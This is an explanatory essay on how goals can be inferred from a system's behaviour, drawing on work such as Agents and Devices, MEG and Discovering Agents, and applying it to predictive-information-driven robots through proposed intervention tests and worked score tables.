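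Inferring a goal from behavior is much harder without assuming that the agent acts optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior, including any biases and mistakes. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Watching the agent in more environments may not help, because a different planner could account for the new behavior as well.

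Preferring simple explanations doesn't reveal which goal, if any, the agent has. Several simple pairs of a reward and a planner produce the same observed policy. One pair has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy. Another rewards whatever the agent actually does and has a planner that always takes the best-rewarded action. A third penalizes whatever the agent does and has a planner that always takes the worst-rewarded action. All three take hardly more space to write down than the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable account of a person's preferences would be longer. For the rolling ring, the three pairs correspond to a mechanism without preferences, a system that wants to travel and does so competently, and a system that hates traveling but always does the opposite of what it wants.

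PI-driven robots are a good test of this problem because we know what quantity drives their updates. The single neuron's switching keeps its average time-local predictive information (TiPI) well below what it could have with fixed parameters. A program that assumed optimal behavior would therefore reject TiPI as the reward, even though researchers derived the neuron's rule from it. To identify TiPI as the reward, the program would have to assume a planner that takes small steps to increase it and regularly undoes its own gains. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and show that observations alone cannot supply them.

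### Agent or device

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) first compares two descriptions of the system, as a device that follows a rule to turn inputs into outputs and as an agent that chooses outputs to serve some objective. The method gives both descriptions equal prior probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from the system's observed behavior.

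The test case was a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four balloons. Described as a device, the triangle can react only to what is in the cell in front of it and to its own last move. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm, in nats, of the probability that each description assigns to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

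| Movement | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

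To handle the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that can switch goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent model's number would have been 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

A simple reaction predicts the path of the triangle facing the walls better than a goal of avoiding them does, although the triangle may seem to want to avoid them. The method would probably classify the rolling ring as a device too, because two short update formulas produce its reversals. The small devices in the experiment store only their last move, while the ring's biases preserve traces of earlier movement. But the general definition lets a device's output depend on its whole history, so the ring's controllers and their updates still qualify as a device.

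The conclusion also depends on which goals the observer considers possible. In the track example, suppose the device knows only its previous move and learns its reactions from the record, like the devices of Orseau and colleagues. If the robot was already moving forward before the record began, the 12 moves have a probability of 1/91 under this device description. If the possible goals are the three kinds of move, the moves have a probability of 1/39 under the agent description, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 70%.

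Now suppose the record stays the same, but the possible goals are the four positions. Half of the 12 moves are then mistakes, whichever position the agent wants to reach. The agent description gives the record a probability of about 1 in 6 million, and the robot is almost certainly a device.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

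The calculation doesn't assume that the system is good at pursuing its goal. For each level of utility that the system could achieve on average, one finds the policy m that achieves exactly this level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score comes from whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behavior:

MEG = max E[Σ (ln m(a|s) − ln(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and smells where the cheese is. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats. If it always goes toward the cheese, it scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

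Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, whether the performance is good or bad. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs toward it. Similarly, a robot that never moved would score well above zero for predictive information (PI), because its PI is as low as possible.

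To use the measure without knowing the goal, one chooses the variables that the goal might be about and takes the best-fitting utility function over them. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this choice matters a great deal. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if its goal may be about its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. The robot on the track shows how far the score can move:

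| What the goal may be about | Score for 12 forward moves |
|---|---|
| The moves | 19.0 bits |
| The positions | 0 bits |
| Pairs of consecutive positions | 19.0 bits |
| The PI of the whole record | 18.0 bits |

The zero depends on runs starting equally often at each position and on a position being worth the same at every step. A robot that circles forward and one that moves at random then both spend equal time at every position, so no preference among positions helps predict which way the robot will go. The last row applies to a robot that can remember which way it started.

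The ring would score very high with respect to its own joint commands, but that score would not show whether it has a goal. Its score with respect to location should be low on open floor if different starts send it left and right equally often.

A robot might get only a modest score for pursuing predictive information (PI) even if it did keep its PI high. Many kinds of movement have high PI, so assuming that the robot pursues it narrows down the next movement only a little. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell because more policies now did well by accident. The score for a narrower goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares. In the same way, "roll to the left" would fit a short run of the ring better than "keep PI high", even if the ring rolled left only because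 of its starting pose.

### Changing what an action does

A record of undisturbed behavior can't show whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would do so. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

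The main example is a mouse on an icy strip with three squares. It starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If someone moves the cheese to the left on most trials and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start to go left. The mouse also adapts to how slippery the ice is. To test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

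A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts. By this standard, the wheeled chains with frozen policies are not agents.

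The single neuron with its updates switched on is a harder case, but it is simple enough to calculate. Let k be the effect of a motor command on the wheel:

s′ = k tanh(Cs + h)

With k = 1 and no bias, the feedback strength C settles near 1.19. Halving k causes the same update rule to raise C to about 2.4, which restores the loop's sensitivity. The neuron thus adapts to the effect of its commands. Disconnecting the motor sets k to 0, so the sensitivity is zero and C stops changing.

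Reversing the motor's wires makes k = −1. The TiPI depends only on the square of the sensitivity, so the rule does not change the sign of C. Each command now turns the wheel against its present direction, and the robot shakes on the spot indefinitely. If the neuron's goal were to travel, the sign of C should reverse. The test therefore suggests that the neuron adapts to preserve a responsive loop, and it is evidence against any goal of travelling.

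This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right goals if the system acts optimally after every change and the experimenter waits until it has finished adapting, but a neuron whose bias keeps swinging meets neither condition. The result also depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is C and h, and the update rule is the process that creates it, then the policy adapts, but if the policy includes the update rule, the whole system is a fixed function of its past readings and never adapts.

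### Tests for the rolling ring

One can intervene on the ring without settling these definitions. A viewer who watched it roll back and forth between two walls might think it was patrolling or trying to reach a particular place. The table lists six possible tests. Martius and colleagues did one of them, freezing, for a few seconds, and the others are proposals.

| Change | Outcome that favors a task goal | Outcome that favors an information objective |
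|---|---|---|
| Move a wall farther out | The ring still turns back at the old spot | It rolls on to the new wall |
| Block a supposed destination | It pushes longer or returns more often than at an identical barrier elsewhere | It behaves the same at both barriers |
| Lock a joint or add a weight | It moves differently but reaches the same place | Its movement and its destination both change |
| Restart it from other poses | All runs end in the same place | Mirrored poses lead to mirrored runs |
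| Freeze the updates | It still heads for the same place | It stops or loses its variety |
| Start it at the supposed destination | It stays there | It leaves |

The ring senses only its joints, not its location, so the outcome in the right-hand column is more likely in every row. Some of the tests would be more informative than others.

Moving the wall can rule out a fixed turning point but not a goal of avoiding walls, since a robot with that goal would also turn at the new wall. To test for that goal, the experimenter should check whether the ring learns to turn before it touches the wall. The ring can do this only if its earlier movement happens to predict the collision.

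The barrier test needs a second, identical barrier as a control. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In the study, a language model navigated small mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Without comparison mazes, an observer might have concluded that the key was one of the model's goals, or that the model chose that route because of the key when it would have taken the route anyway.

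Arghal and colleagues also reflected and rotated whole mazes, including the target, and found no significant change in performance. For the ring, the experimenter should reflect only the robot and leave its surroundings unchanged. The robot's controllers all follow the same rule and exchange no signals, so on a flat floor in a noise-free simulation, a mirrored pose with mirrored parameters should lead to a mirrored path. If the robot preferred a place to the left, the two paths would not mirror each other.

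Altering the ring's body tests whether it compensates. For example, an added weight might make the ring roll more easily to the right. A robot with a destination on the left would then have to find another way of moving, but the PI rule has no term that would correct the drift.

Freezing a robot's parameters is the weakest test of what its movement is for, because it mainly shows whether the movement depends on parameter updates. The ring stopped when Martius and colleagues froze it, but the wheeled chains kept exploring with frozen policies, even though researchers had derived both learning rules from predictive information (PI). A robot that had finished learning to reach a place would also keep moving, while one that used changing parameters to remember its destination might stop.

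A more informative test is to start the system in a state that already meets its supposed goal, whether that goal is a location or a high PI. At C = 1, h = 0 and a reading close to zero, the single neuron's TiPI is almost twice the average over its slow cycle. If high TiPI were its goal, the neuron should stay in this state, but the update rule drives it away and it starts switching again.

The outcomes in the right-hand column are therefore evidence against a task goal, but they don't show that the robot has an information goal. Homeokinesis would produce much the same outcomes in most rows, and the Lego robot with fixed parameters would also keep rolling until it reached a wall that someone had moved.

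To test for PI specifically, the experimenter would have to change how predictable the surroundings are without changing the supposed task. For example, half of the floor could be randomly slippery. A system that pursued high PI over long periods should spend more time on the firm half if its movements there are just as varied and easier to predict. The ring's rule leaves out the uncertainty term, so it gives the ring no such preference. If the ring were on the firm half more often, the experimenter would still have to rule out that it simply rolls better there.

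### How much more observation could reveal

An observer can't avoid such tests by watching the agent for longer in the same environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far an agent's behavior in one environment determines its choices in another. It makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent maximizes its expected utility, that the observer can record that utility, and that the agent knows exactly what its actions do in the first environment.

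In one example, a medical AI that chooses between two treatments has to start treating patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two possible internal models of the disease can both fit everything observed so far but lead the AI to choose opposite treatments for the new patients. The AI's preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. Records from several known environments narrow the range, which is a good reason to move the ring's walls and alter its body.

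The range widens if the agent pursues something other than the utility the observer records. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. The preference could then lie between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the record provides no information about the new environment. Someone who records how far the ring travels is in roughly this position, and the ring also doesn't maximize anything.

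Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. This requires an agent that maximizes its utility perfectly in every new environment, and an observer who sees everything and can freely design the environments. The simulated ring meets the conditions for the observer but not for the agent.

Even perfect experiments can't distinguish between goals that always lead to the same behavior. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) expresses this limit in bits. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviors, observing the behavior can reveal at most one bit about the goal. On the track, "move forward", "pass the positions in ascending order" and "complete as many forward laps as possible" all lead to the same 12 moves.

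Some methods also find a goal because they assume there is one. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers beliefs, desires and goals from the paths of simulated agents. The program chooses from a fixed list of goals, so it would choose one even for the path of a PI-driven robot. The paper acknowledges that beliefs, desires and goals have no clear definition for a system that doesn't act on beliefs and desires.

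Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior alone can mislead, since a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it, or may behave well for reasons unrelated to the supposed goal. They therefore also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the language model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its target.

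A probe could also mislead. The single neuron's bias falls while the robot drives forward, so it roughly records how far the robot has come since its last reversal. If the robot always turned at the same two walls, a probe could learn to read its location from the bias, which might look like evidence of an internal map. But the bias does not represent location, so the probe would give wrong answers once someone moved a wall.

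### Whether predictive success is enough

A defender of goal attribution can reply that this search for the real goal is misguided. Under the intentional stance, which MacDermott and colleagues took as their starting point, ascribing a goal to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system will do. A viewer who thinks the ring wants to get somewhere will correctly expect it to leave the wall, and that prediction may be all the viewer needs.

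Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, agree that there is no objective fact for such methods to measure. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They give the example of a mouse in a maze where every path ends in the same black hole, so the mouse reaches the hole just as well by moving at random as by trying to get there. Similarly, in a corridor with two end walls, any ring that rolls far enough in one direction will reach a wall, so its arrival is not evidence that reaching the wall was its goal.

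They also ask how an observer could tell a goal from a slightly more detailed one, such as whether the goal is to eat cheese or to eat this particular piece. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that many attributions to a language model might lead to identical predictions in the situations that matter, and that there may be no fact about which is true.

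If this is right, the observer has no reason to choose between attributions that predict equally well everywhere. But two attributions can agree on one run and differ sharply on the next. Suppose the robot on the track makes 12 forward moves, then 12 backward moves after a restart. Allow each hypothesis a 1% chance of error per move, split equally between the other two moves.

| Hypothesis | First run, compared with random choice | Second run | Total |
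|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal is to move forward | +18.8 bits | −72.7 bits | −53.9 bits |
| Its goal is maximal PI | +17.8 bits | +17.8 bits | +35.7 bits |
| It keeps going the way it started | +17.8 bits | +17.8 bits | +35.7 bits |

The forward goal is the best predictor when the observer has seen only the first run, but it is far worse than random guessing after the second. Predictive success can therefore justify attributing a goal only for the range of situations in which the attribution has been tested. MacDermott and colleagues note the same limitation in their own score, which depends on the situations the system happens to encounter. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that fit by coincidence.

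The last two rows are equal because the hypothesis that ascribes a goal and the one that describes a habit make the same predictions. For the single neuron, an intervention can distinguish both from the robot's actual behavior, since the robot neither stays where its TiPI is high nor keeps moving in the same direction indefinitely. The best way to predict its next reversal is to use the two update formulas for C and h, if their current values are known.
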